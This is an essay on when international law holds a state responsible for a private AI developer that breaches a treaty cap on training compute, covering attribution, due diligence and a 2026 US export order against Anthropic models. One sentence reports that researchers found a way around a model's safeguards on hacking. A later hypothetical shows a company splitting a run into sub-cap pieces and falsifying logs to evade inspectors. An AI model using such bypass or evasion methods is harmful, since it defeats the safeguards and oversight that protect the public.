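# Holding states responsible for breaches by private AI developers

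## How treaties bind states when companies do the work

State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes. It matters for artificial intelligence because treaties bind states, while private companies train most of the largest AI models. If a company did something forbidden by a treaty restricting AI development, the treaty's wording and the general rules of state responsibility, which are much older than AI, would determine whether the company's government had broken the treaty.

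A treaty could cap the size of training runs. Developers, the companies and groups that train or modify AI models, train a model by performing arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the number of operations is a rough measure of the scale of training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposals, four of which set a numerical ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Their ceiling is close to the scale of ordinary commercial training. By their figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴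 operations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B.

Suppose a treaty with the 10²⁴ cap is in force, and a private company in state A, which is a party, secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company never signed the treaty. A's government did, but it did not train the model and may not have known about it. State B, another party, complains. Has A broken the treaty?

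The case could easily be more complicated. The company might rent computing power from a cloud provider, in a data centre in a third country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among its open problems how an inspector would decide whether the cloud provider or the customer is to blame, and whether a company's violation has its government's backing. For now, this section keeps to the simple case of one company and one state.

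### The legal position of companies

States are the usual parties to treaties, and a treaty does not ordinarily create duties for anyone else. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), took this as settled in a 1928 case about railway officials in Danzig. But it added that the parties to a treaty may intend to create rights and obligations for individuals that national courts can enforce.

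Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect obligations. A direct obligation binds the company under international law itself. An indirect one requires the state to regulate the company, so the company's own duty arises under national law. Vazquez observes in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* that international law regulates companies indirectly, with very few exceptions. Matos (2026) explains in *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors* that a company that breaks the national rule is liable under national law. If the state never made the rule, or made it badly, the state is liable internationally and the company is not.

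In practice, treaties therefore depend mostly on national implementation, meaning the laws, regulators and prosecutions by which states make their rules binding on people and companies. The AI proposals take the same approach. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under this regime, each state would prohibit large training runs through domestic measures, and international verification would give its rivals some assurance that it had done so.

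International law does bind private parties directly in some cases, but these cover little that a developer does. International criminal law binds individuals, and parts of the law of war bind armed groups. The UN Security Council has addressed resolutions to private persons. A list of propositions on the website Conflict of Laws adds the rules on deep seabed activities and various civil liability treaties, both of which place international obligations on companies. In *Nevsun Resources v Araya*, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that customary international law, the unwritten law formed by consistent state practice that states regard as binding, could bind a mining company. Human rights law has not been extended as far to companies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, accepts that international human rights law does not oblige private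 developers to take precautions against AI as an existential threat.

Matos argues that states can impose international obligations on private persons without their consent, within limits such as respect for other states' sovereignty. If so, an AI treaty could in principle bind developers directly. But writing "No developer shall" into the treaty would not be enough. Matos adopts a test from the legal scholar Markos Karavias, under which a company has a true international obligation only if the rule applies to it directly, a breach makes the company itself responsible under international law, and a court or tribunal can judge the matter by applying international law. The ICJ could not be that court, since it hears disputes only between states. The drafters would have to set up another tribunal or rely on national courts.

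Governments have shown little interest in binding companies directly by treaty. They have been negotiating a UN treaty on business and human rights since 2014, but Matos notes that the draft addresses only states. The German newspaper taz reported in *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft* that the October 2026 round produced only a new timetable, with the next draft due in February. The parties still disagree over whether the treaty should cover all companies or only transnational ones.

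Relying on governments is risky because a government may not do its part. Parella (2023), in *International Law in the Boardroom*, describes the conventional "state pathway", in which international law binds governments and governments then bind companies, and argues that it is not robust. She also found American companies complying with international laws where that pathway had broken down. So a company may well respect a training cap that its government has neglected to enact, but the government would still be obliged to enact it.

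### The two conditions of a wrongful act

In 2001, the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's expert body on international law, adopted the ILC Articles, which set out the general rules on when a state is responsible. The UN General Assembly commended them to governments that December but did not turn them into a treaty. Courts still treat them as a largely accurate statement of customary law.

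Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal step of treating a person's or company's act as the act of a state. Conduct includes omissions, which are especially important in cases involving companies because what a government did wrong will often be something it failed to do.

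Conduct can meet one condition without meeting the other. If a government laboratory in state A trains a model below the cap, the act is A's, but A has breached nothing. If a private company goes over the cap, and the treaty provides only that "no party shall train" such a model, the forbidden training has happened, but it may not be A's act. B's complaint requires the same conduct to meet both conditions.

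Damage is not a third condition for responsibility. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on states' obligations in respect of climate change, the Court stated that a wrongful act attributable to a state is enough for responsibility, whether or not it causes harm. Harm becomes relevant when someone claims reparation. State A could therefore be responsible for an oversized training run even if the resulting model never harmed anyone. This suits a treaty meant to act before harm occurs.

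The commentary to the ILC Articles, printed in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2008), separates primary rules, which define a state's obligations, from secondary rules, which govern when a state is responsible for breaching those obligations and what the legal consequences are. The Articles contain only secondary rules, so they have no rules about AI, pollution or weapons. The 10²⁴ cap would be a primary rule and would have to come from the treaty. If a state breached it, the secondary rules would require that state to stop, to offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and to make reparation for any injury. They would also allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop its breach.

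A treaty can replace the general rules on state responsibility with its own, but otherwise they still apply. The ICJ found no sign in the climate treaties that the parties had meant to exclude the general rules, so it applied them to breaches of those treaties. An AI treaty that doesn't mention responsibility would presumably be treated the same way.

If the oversized run harmed nobody, State A could also object that State B has no standing to complain. The Court rejected that kind of objection for the main climate obligations because the treaties protect an interest common to all the parties, which means any party may invoke another's responsibility. There would be a good argument for reading a cap meant to avert a global danger the same way, though careful drafters would write the right to complain into the text rather than leave it to a court.

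### Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

Whether A has breached the treaty also depends on the kind of obligation it accepted. An obligation of result requires a state to secure an outcome, and the state breaches it if that outcome does not occur. An obligation of conduct requires only a certain effort, so a state can meet it even if the bad outcome occurs.

The ICJ found both an obligation of result and an obligation of conduct in Article 4, paragraph 2, of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The first sentence requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan. This is an obligation of result, so a state that submits no plan is in breach, however hard it tried. The second sentence requires parties to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving what they planned. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state must make its best efforts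 to meet its target but does not guarantee that it will. The Court judged those efforts by a demanding standard.

The Court cautioned that neither obligations of conduct nor obligations of result are automatically more demanding, that the two are not always clearly distinct, and that some obligations have features of both. Even the duty to submit a plan is not purely formal, because the plan's content also counts towards compliance.

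Small differences in the treaty's wording could decide the case against state A. If the treaty required each party to criminalise oversized training runs within a year and A had not done so, A would be in breach the day after the deadline, even if no company had trained anything. If it required each party to take all appropriate measures to prevent such runs, A might have a complete defence, because it had a law and competent inspectors, and the company deceived them. If it provided that no run above the cap shall take place on any party's territory, A would on the natural reading be in breach as soon as the company exceeded the cap, no matter how careful A had been. Governments that cannot monitor every data centre have reason to be wary of the last wording.

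### Four routes from a private act to a state's responsibility

B might argue in four ways that the company's training run makes A responsible. The arguments differ mainly in what B has to prove.

| Route | What the complainant must prove |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The company's act was in law the state's own act, and the treaty forbade the state to do it. |
| Lack of due care | The state did not make the effort that it could reasonably have made to prevent the breach. |
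| Failure to legislate or enforce | The treaty required a law or its enforcement, and the state did not provide it. |
| Treaty-based answerability | The treaty makes the state answer for this kind of private activity, and the state has not met the terms on which it agreed to do so. |

Attribution is the most direct accusation and often the hardest to prove. A company's act does not become the state's merely because the company is incorporated or pays taxes there. B would need to show a closer tie, for instance that A's government directed the training run, and the evidence would probably be in A's own files.

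The argument from lack of due diligence avoids that problem. Due diligence is the standard of care by which a state is judged when it must prevent harm or breaches by others. In the climate proceedings, some governments told the ICJ that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private firms, since the firms' conduct was not attributable to them. The Court answered that states have a duty to regulate those firms. The wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, not the emission itself, so the question of attributing private conduct "does not arise". Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) likewise reads the opinion as creating no direct obligations for businesses while affirming that states must regulate them.

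This reasoning would apply only partly to AI. Advisory opinions have considerable authority but are not binding. More importantly, the Court based the duty to regulate on climate treaties and on a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. A training cap would need a comparable duty behind it, and the safest option would be to state that duty in the AI treaty.

A failure to legislate or enforce overlaps with a lack of due care, since a careful state will usually pass laws. But a treaty can also demand the law outright, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. B can then show a breach fairly easily, because whether A has a statute is public record and B need not show that a reasonable government would have passed one. Enforcement is harder to assess from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests reporting requirements, which would help because a host government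 or a cloud provider may reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international inspector does. If the treaty obliged A to report violations it detected, B could complain of A's failure to report without having to prove that A was behind the run.

The last route depends on a treaty in which the state has already accepted responsibility for private operators. The standard example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose parties bear international responsibility for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. Some such clauses require only that the state supervise operators properly, while others come close to treating the operator's conduct as the state's own.

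Attribution makes the company's act the state's act. Under the other three routes, the state is at fault for failing in its own duty to take care, to legislate, or to honour its undertaking to answer for the operator. The difference affects how an international body would word a finding, its formal decision on whether an obligation was met. If B proved attribution, the finding could read "State A trained a model above the cap." If B proved a lack of due care, the accurate wording would be "State A failed to take the measures required of it to prevent training above the cap", with the company's training run cited as evidence of what A's failure allowed.

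The remedy would change as well. A state that carried out a forbidden run itself must stop it, while one that failed to regulate must start regulating, which could mean new legislation and an inspectorate with the power to enter data centres. If B also sought compensation, it would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its injury. For a failure to regulate, B would have to connect its loss to the missing regulation, and A could reply that the company would have gone ahead anyway.

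## When a company's act counts as the act of the state

To attribute the company's training run to state A, state B has to show that it falls under at least one of the rules of attribution in the ILC Articles. Four of them could plausibly apply to an AI developer. Article 4 covers the state's own organs, and Article 5 covers bodies given public powers by law. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 covers conduct that the state later adopts as its own.

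### State organs and public powers

An organ under Article 4 is any part of the machinery of the state, such as a ministry, an army or a provincial government. The evidence is mostly public and includes the statute that set the body up, its place in the budget and its chain of command. National law normally settles whether a body is an organ, but a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that functions as one by refusing to call it an organ. If A is a federal state and one of its provinces runs the laboratory, A is responsible for the laboratory's conduct even if the central government has no power to give the province orders.

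If A's defence ministry runs the laboratory, the oversized training run is A's act, even if the laboratory's director ignored a standing order to stay below the cap. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for organs that disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that went with it. A rogue engineer using a government laboratory's chips would be in much the same position, unlike a rogue engineer at a private company.

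A government may well set up its national AI laboratory as a company, which would make the laboratory's conduct harder to attribute to the state. The ILC's commentary presumes that a company is separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries created to settle claims after the Iranian revolution, took this view in the SEDCO case. A state-owned oil company had in effect seized property, but nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure, so the tribunal did not attribute it to Iran. In Foremost Tehran, there was evidence that the state had used its control over a company to get a particular result, and the tribunal did attribute the company's conduct to Iran. For a state-owned AI laboratory, B would therefore want board minutes or a ministerial letter about the training run itself, because proof that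 A owns every share would not be enough.

Article 5 can apply to a wholly private company, but only while it exercises public power that the law has given it. The commentary's example is a railway company with police powers, whose conduct is an act of the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. Suppose A's law empowered a leading developer to inspect its rivals' data centres for violations of the cap. Those inspections would be A's acts, and B would not have to show that A controlled how the company carried them out. The developer's training runs would still be commercial activity, so Article 5 would not cover them.

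### Instructions, direction and control

Most disputes about private developers would depend on Article 8. Proof of instructions, direction or control is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that B complains of. An instruction is the easiest to picture. An official tells the company to carry out the run, and it does. Control is more contentious, and the leading cases on how much control a claimant must prove all arose from wars.

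In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for the acts of the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had selected their leaders, trained and equipped them, and helped to plan operations and choose targets. Nicaragua argued that this made everything the contras did an act of the United States, including their violations of the laws of war. The Court disagreed. It could infer only a partial dependence on American aid, and even general control over a highly dependent force would not show that the United States had directed particular abuses. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own support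 of the contras, and for certain operations in which it had taken part or given directions.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia openly disagreed in 1999. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was accused of crimes against civilians in 1992, and some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international. That depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The Appeals Chamber held that it had, because Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the army. Beyond financing and equipping the army, Yugoslavia had helped plan and supervise its operations, and the judges did not require proof that it had directed each one. They saw no reason for international law to set a high threshold in every case. For individuals and groups without a military structure, however, they still required specific instructions.

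The ICJ returned to the question in the 2007 Bosnian Genocide case, brought by Bosnia against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, which the Court held was genocide. Belgrade had funded the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. The Court first asked whether the army depended so completely on Belgrade that it amounted to an organ of the state, and found that it did not. It then asked whether Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled the massacre, and found no proof that it had. The judges thought overall control might be a suitable test for classifying a war, but they rejected it as a rule of state responsibility. A state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the test would extend responsibility well beyond that. The Court still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide.

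B would therefore still have to meet the effective control test before the ICJ. In an AI case, B would need to prove that A's officials controlled the training run itself, for example by setting its size, or by deciding when it started and whether it went past the cap. Control over some other part of the company's business would not count.

### Defence contracts and state investment

If the company earned most of its income from A's ministry of defence, that would not make the training run A's act, just as the contras' financial dependence on the United States did not make their abuses American acts. The terms of the contract matter much more. If A's contract commissions a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, it is an instruction, so the run is attributable to A.

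A more likely contract would specify what the model must be able to do and leave the method to the company. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The test is whether the unlawful act was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. If the company could have built the model below the cap, exceeding it was the company's own decision. But if the ministry demanded a level of performance that both sides knew was impossible below the cap, B would have a reasonable argument that the breach was incidental to the task. To support that argument, B would need the technical specification, the computing budget and the correspondence.

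Contractors can also refuse a government's terms. Nolan recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic rejected contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court. A government that has to penalise a supplier for rejecting its terms does not control that supplier in the sense of Article 8.

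Attribution becomes much easier once the armed forces use the model, since soldiers are organs of the state. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that responsibility can arise even earlier, when a state develops or buys military AI without ensuring that it complies with the state's international obligations. The state would then be responsible for its own failure, which would not make the contractor's training run an act of the state.

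State investment raises the same question as state ownership, but it is weaker evidence that the company's act was the state's. If A's sovereign wealth fund merely holds a third of the shares and collects dividends, B has no basis for attributing the oversized run to A. B could begin to make a case if a director appointed by A voted for the run because a minister told them to. If A held a veto over large training runs and failed to use it, that would show that A could have stopped the run, which matters for due diligence, but not that A directed it.

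### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the letter to reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the model's hacking abilities.

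Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 before the controls ended, after the government approved this on 26 June.

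Nobody has suggested that the shutdown broke a treaty. But suppose the United States had promised a trading partner that the partner's citizens and companies would keep access to American AI services. Which parts of the shutdown would count as acts of the United States?

The Commerce Department's letter would certainly count as an act of the United States, because the department is an organ of the state. Mayer Brown calls it novel for the department to treat access to a model as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter's legal backing as uncertain. Neither point would help the United States before an international tribunal, since a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their powers.

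Cutting off foreign users could well count as conduct on the state's instructions. Obeying a law, such as by paying tax, does not usually make a company an agent of the state. But this order was directed at one company and two named models, and Anthropic's only alternative to cutting off those users was to apply for licences. The trading partner might not need to argue this point, because it could complain about the letter itself and treat the loss of access as a consequence.

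Whether cutting off everyone else counts as an act of the state is more doubtful. The definition of a foreign person given in the Harvard Law Review essay excludes US citizens, lawful residents and companies incorporated in the United States. The partner's companies might well have American subsidiaries staffed by Americans, and any such subsidiaries lost access too. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

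There is still an argument for attributing the general shutdown to the state. Anthropic called it the "net effect" of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the company had no other way to comply that evening, the shutdown was arguably incidental to what the government had demanded. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. The government also seems to have wanted the model withdrawn. The White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official likewise said that the administration had tried and failed to get a pause.

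These accounts suggest that the government welcomed a general shutdown, but also that Anthropic was acting on a narrower order, not on the request for a general shutdown, and chose how to comply. The public evidence better supports the view that the United States instructed the cut-off of foreign users and only caused the rest. Private communications could change that conclusion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities. If officials were by then also deciding which American organisations could use the model, their direction went further than the text of the first letter.

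None of this would make training the models an act of the United States. No official is reported to have told Anthropic to train them. If a treaty cap had forbidden the training run, the June order would show only that the government could act against a model within days of its release.

An informal request may sometimes be enough, because the test under Article 8 is whether the company was in fact acting on the state's instructions, which need not be legally binding. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A developer that agrees to such a request may be carrying out the government's wishes or may have its own commercial reasons. In Mayer Brown's account of a similar request, the company called it the strongest path to broader availability. A claimant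 would have to show that the company limited the release because of the request and not because of its own plans.

### Conduct that a state adopts

A state can also adopt private conduct as its own after the fact. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. In the Tehran Hostages case of 1980, the ICJ found that the militants were at first acting privately, and that Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy and end the seizure. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that the occupation was an act of Iran from that point.

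Article 11 follows the judgment, but under the commentary, approval alone does not amount to adoption. The state must clearly and unequivocally accept the conduct as its own, through words or actions. It would not be enough for A's science minister to congratulate the company on its new model. The case would be much closer to Tehran if A learned that the model had been trained unlawfully, refused to have it deleted and put it to work in its ministries. B would also find adoption easier to prove than attribution under Article 8, since governments usually announce such decisions or act on them in public.

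B would still have to show which conduct A had adopted, because a state can adopt some of a company's conduct without the rest. A might adopt the use of the model but not its training, which would weaken B's case if the treaty banned only training. But the commentary favours giving an unqualified adoption retroactive effect. Adoption requires more than approval, so the general shutdown in June 2026 was not adopted either. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which is approval at most.

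### The case for an easier test

The usual links between a developer and its government are money, permits and rules, and none of them normally satisfies these tests. Under Nicaragua, funding alone is not enough. A licence to train models permits a commercial activity, whereas Article 5 applies only if the law gives the company a public power. (If A licensed a run that the treaty forbade, the licence would be A's own act and might be a breach.) Regulation weighs against attribution, because a company that secretly exceeds a legal cap is disobeying the state. Most private breaches will therefore not be acts of the state.

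Some lawyers would say that makes it too easy for governments to avoid responsibility. Suppose A wants a forbidden model. It finances a friendly company and puts officials on the committee that plans the company's research, but makes sure nobody writes down an instruction to exceed the cap. B would probably lose under the effective control test, and A's chances would improve the better it kept its involvement out of the records. The judges in Tadić had this sort of evasion in mind. The overall control test would let B rely on the officials' part in planning and supervising the work.

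The looser test would not let B rely on funding or shares alone, because Tadić also required more than money and equipment. That test also may not apply to a company. A company has a hierarchy, as an army does, but the judges were concerned with military organisation and kept the stricter test for other groups. So the choice of test would change the result mainly for developers whose work the government helps to run.

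The ICJ's objection is strong for those developers. If A's officials approve the company's research plans and audit it every quarter, but the company's managers hide an oversized training run from them, the overall control test could lead to a finding that A trained a model that it had banned and that its officials did not suspect existed. The test could also discourage the close supervision of developers that a training cap depends on. If planning meetings and audits count towards control, a government can reduce its risk of being held responsible by taking part in fewer of them.

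B can also complain that A failed to prevent the run, which weakens the argument for an easier test. Governments that want to answer for private developers more broadly can agree on a special rule, as they did for space.

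## Due diligence: the duty to prevent breaches by private actors

If state B cannot show that the training run was state A's own act, it can still complain that A did too little to prevent it. Bosnia won part of its case this way after the ICJ refused to attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. Penelope Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the duty to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property. Three later cases, about a smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill, gave the duty much of its present content.

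### The smelter, the minefield and the pulp mill

The smelter belonged to a private company, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, and was at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from its stacks drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. In a convention of 1935, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with any later damage. The tribunal's two awards appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938 it awarded another $78,000 for damage to land and timber, but nothing for livestock, town property or lost business, because those losses were unproven or too remote.

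The Trail Smelter tribunal held in its final award of March 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, and that the claimant must establish the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they relied on US Supreme Court cases between American states. They also put the smelter under a permanent system of control, after a trial period in which two scientists directed the plant's operations.

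Lawyers often cite Trail Smelter first for the duty to prevent harm, but it is weak evidence about due diligence. Canada had already accepted international responsibility for the damage in the convention, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had supervised the company carelessly. The tribunal held Canada responsible "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which sounds more like attribution. But it added that, apart from the convention, Canada had a duty to see to it that the smelter's conduct complied with international law.

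In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the International Court of Justice's decision depended on what Albania knew about mines in its waters. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines there, near the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 men died. A sweep three weeks later found 22 moored mines, all recently laid. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, connived in laying them, or at least known they were there. The Court never established who laid them.

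The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew what went on in them, and did not shift the burden of proof. But it also held that a state cannot answer an inquiry merely by pleading ignorance. Since a foreign victim can seldom gather direct evidence on another state's territory, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no reasonable doubt. There was plenty of such evidence against Albania, which had kept a close watch on the channel and whose coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the explosions it opened no investigation, and it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the minefield. The Court's experts ran a blacked-out boat past the site of an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and people on shore saw and heard it. The minelayers would have needed to spend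 at least two hours close to the coast.

The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, and Albania had failed in that duty. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to warn the British ships, because a lookout had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. This reasoning could help B a good deal, because B could win by showing that A knew of the oversized run and let it continue, even if B never found out which data centre customer carried it out.

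*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2010, is closer to ordinary company regulation. In 2003 and 2005 Uruguay gave environmental authorisations for two privately owned mills on the River Uruguay, which it shares with Argentina. One of them, the Orion mill, began operating in November 2007. A 1975 treaty required each state to tell a joint river commission about such plans before authorising them, and to notify and negotiate with the other state if the plans might cause it significant damage. The Court held by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken these procedural duties because it issued the authorisations without informing the commission and authorised construction before the negotiation period ended.

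The Court rejected Argentina's pollution claim by 11 votes to 3. The duty to prevent pollution was a duty of due diligence, which the Court said requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with a certain vigilance, and supervise public and private operators. The Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill's effluent had harmed the river, and Argentina had not shown that the discharges exceeded the commission's limits. The Court refused to order the mill dismantled or to award compensation, so the only remedy for the procedural breach was a declaration that Uruguay had committed it.

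Dates and documents proved the procedural breach, but the pollution claim required scientific proof about the state of the river. A complaint about an AI developer would probably also combine a procedural claim that documents could prove with a substantive claim that required technical evidence. The European Society of International Law's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* notes that the Court did not accept Argentina's view that a procedural failure necessarily breaches the duty to prevent harm. So if A failed to give B the notice of a large training run that their treaty required, B could expect a declaration that A had breached that obligation, but would still have to prove separately that A had supervised the company badly.

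### Private companies in the 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ drew on all three cases in its July 2025 climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of climate change* (United Nations, 2025). It based states' duty to regulate companies on three bodies of law.

Under the Paris Agreement, states must use due diligence in pursuing measures to limit emissions, including emissions from private activities. The Court quoted the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which had called due diligence "particularly relevant" where private persons carry out most of the activity. Under customary law, states must have rules that cover both public and private operators, and must back them with effective monitoring and enforcement. Under human rights law, states must take measures to protect the climate system, and these may include regulating private actors.

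Besides missing laws, the Court mentioned licences to explore for fossil fuels and subsidies for producing them, either of which may form part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate. The state itself grants both, even though a company does the drilling. For AI, the equivalent might be a permit for a data centre that officials know will host a forbidden run, or cheap public electricity to power it.

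The duty is one of conduct, so a state is responsible only if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent the harm. The Court called this standard stringent for climate change, but the reason it gave does not easily apply to AI, because it relied on scientific reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that had established the danger beyond dispute.

### How a reviewer would judge a government's effort

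Due diligence depends on what is reasonable in a state's circumstances, but the Court said a reviewer should assess it objectively, so A's own opinion that it did enough would not settle the matter.

A reviewer would probably start with what A knew or should have known. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, a speech to fellow members of the ILC, Mario Oyarzábal (2026) links the "ought to have known" standard to the vigilance expected of good government. On this view, a state should know more as technology improves. A government that already collects data on chip imports and electricity use would struggle to explain why it never noticed a large new cluster of AI chips.

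The duty can give governments a reason not to inspect data centres, since inspections create records that could later prove a government knew about a forbidden run. Albania lost largely because it had watched its waters so closely. A government that never inspects might hope to plead ignorance, but later cases make that plea much weaker, because vigilance is now part of the duty and the climate opinion requires states to seek out the scientific information they need to assess a risk. Still, knowledge may often be easier to prove against a government that has an inspectorate. A treaty can reduce the problem by making inspection compulsory.

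The state's means also matter, including its money, expert staff, legal powers and influence over the company. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026, which led to the withdrawal of two models within hours, is evidence that the United States has considerable means. The ICJ expects states to use readily available technology to deal with a risk, although cost may affect what is reasonable. If a cheap and reliable device for metering AI chips came on the market, a rich state that declined to use it would need a good explanation.

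A state must take more care when the possible harm is graver. The Court considers probability and severity together, so a small chance of an enormous harm can require as much care as a large chance of a moderate one. It also requires states to consider cumulative effects, since activities that are insignificant on their own may be harmful in combination. An inspectorate could fall short of this requirement if it checked each training run separately and never asked whether several of them were building the same model.

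The duty requires more than legislation. The Court described a national system of laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, which the state must monitor to make sure it works. Where a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that someone assesses the risk beforehand. In some cases it must notify and consult the states that might be affected. A reviewer would want to see inspection reports, staffing figures and records of penalties, as well as the statute.

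Once a state has been warned, its duty depends on what it can do in the time available. In Corfu Channel, two hours was enough time to warn approaching ships, though hardly enough to clear a minefield. Similarly, a government that learns of a forbidden run on a Friday evening may not be able to finish an investigation by Monday, but it can order the company to stop and preserve its records.

### The same breach in two states

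Suppose a treaty requires each party to take all appropriate measures to prevent training runs above 10²⁴ operations. One developer has subsidiaries in C and D, two rich states that are parties to the treaty. Each subsidiary secretly trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, each run takes 1,000 chips about 87 days.

C licenses every large computing cluster. Operators file monthly usage logs, and inspectors compare the logs with electricity records and make unannounced visits. The subsidiary in C obtains approval for four separate runs of 7.5 × 10²³ operations, each below the cap. It trains the same model across all four runs and files false logs describing four different models. Three weeks after the last run, an inspector compares saved copies of the models and discovers the deception. C suspends the licence, seizes the model, informs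 the other parties and starts a prosecution.

D has a statute that bans runs above the cap, but no licences, no register of clusters and no inspectors. On day 30 an engineer at the subsidiary writes to the responsible ministry, giving the size and location of the run. The ministry files the letter. The run finishes 57 days later, and D's government takes no action until newspapers report on the model.

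| What a reviewer would ask | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| Did it know, or should it have known? | Not before the audit, because the company falsified its logs | Yes, from day 30 at the latest |
| What means did it have? | Money, inspectors and the power to suspend licences | Similar money, and a ban that it could have enforced through the courts |
| How grave was the possible harm? | The same in both states | The same in both states |
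| Did it legislate, monitor and enforce? | All three | It only legislated |
| Did it act once warned? | Yes, promptly | No |

C has probably met its obligation, even though the forbidden model exists. C had a working system, and although the company evaded it by fraud, C then used it to catch the company. D has breached the treaty. The letter makes the case against D easy, because D's officials had 57 days in which to telephone the data centre.

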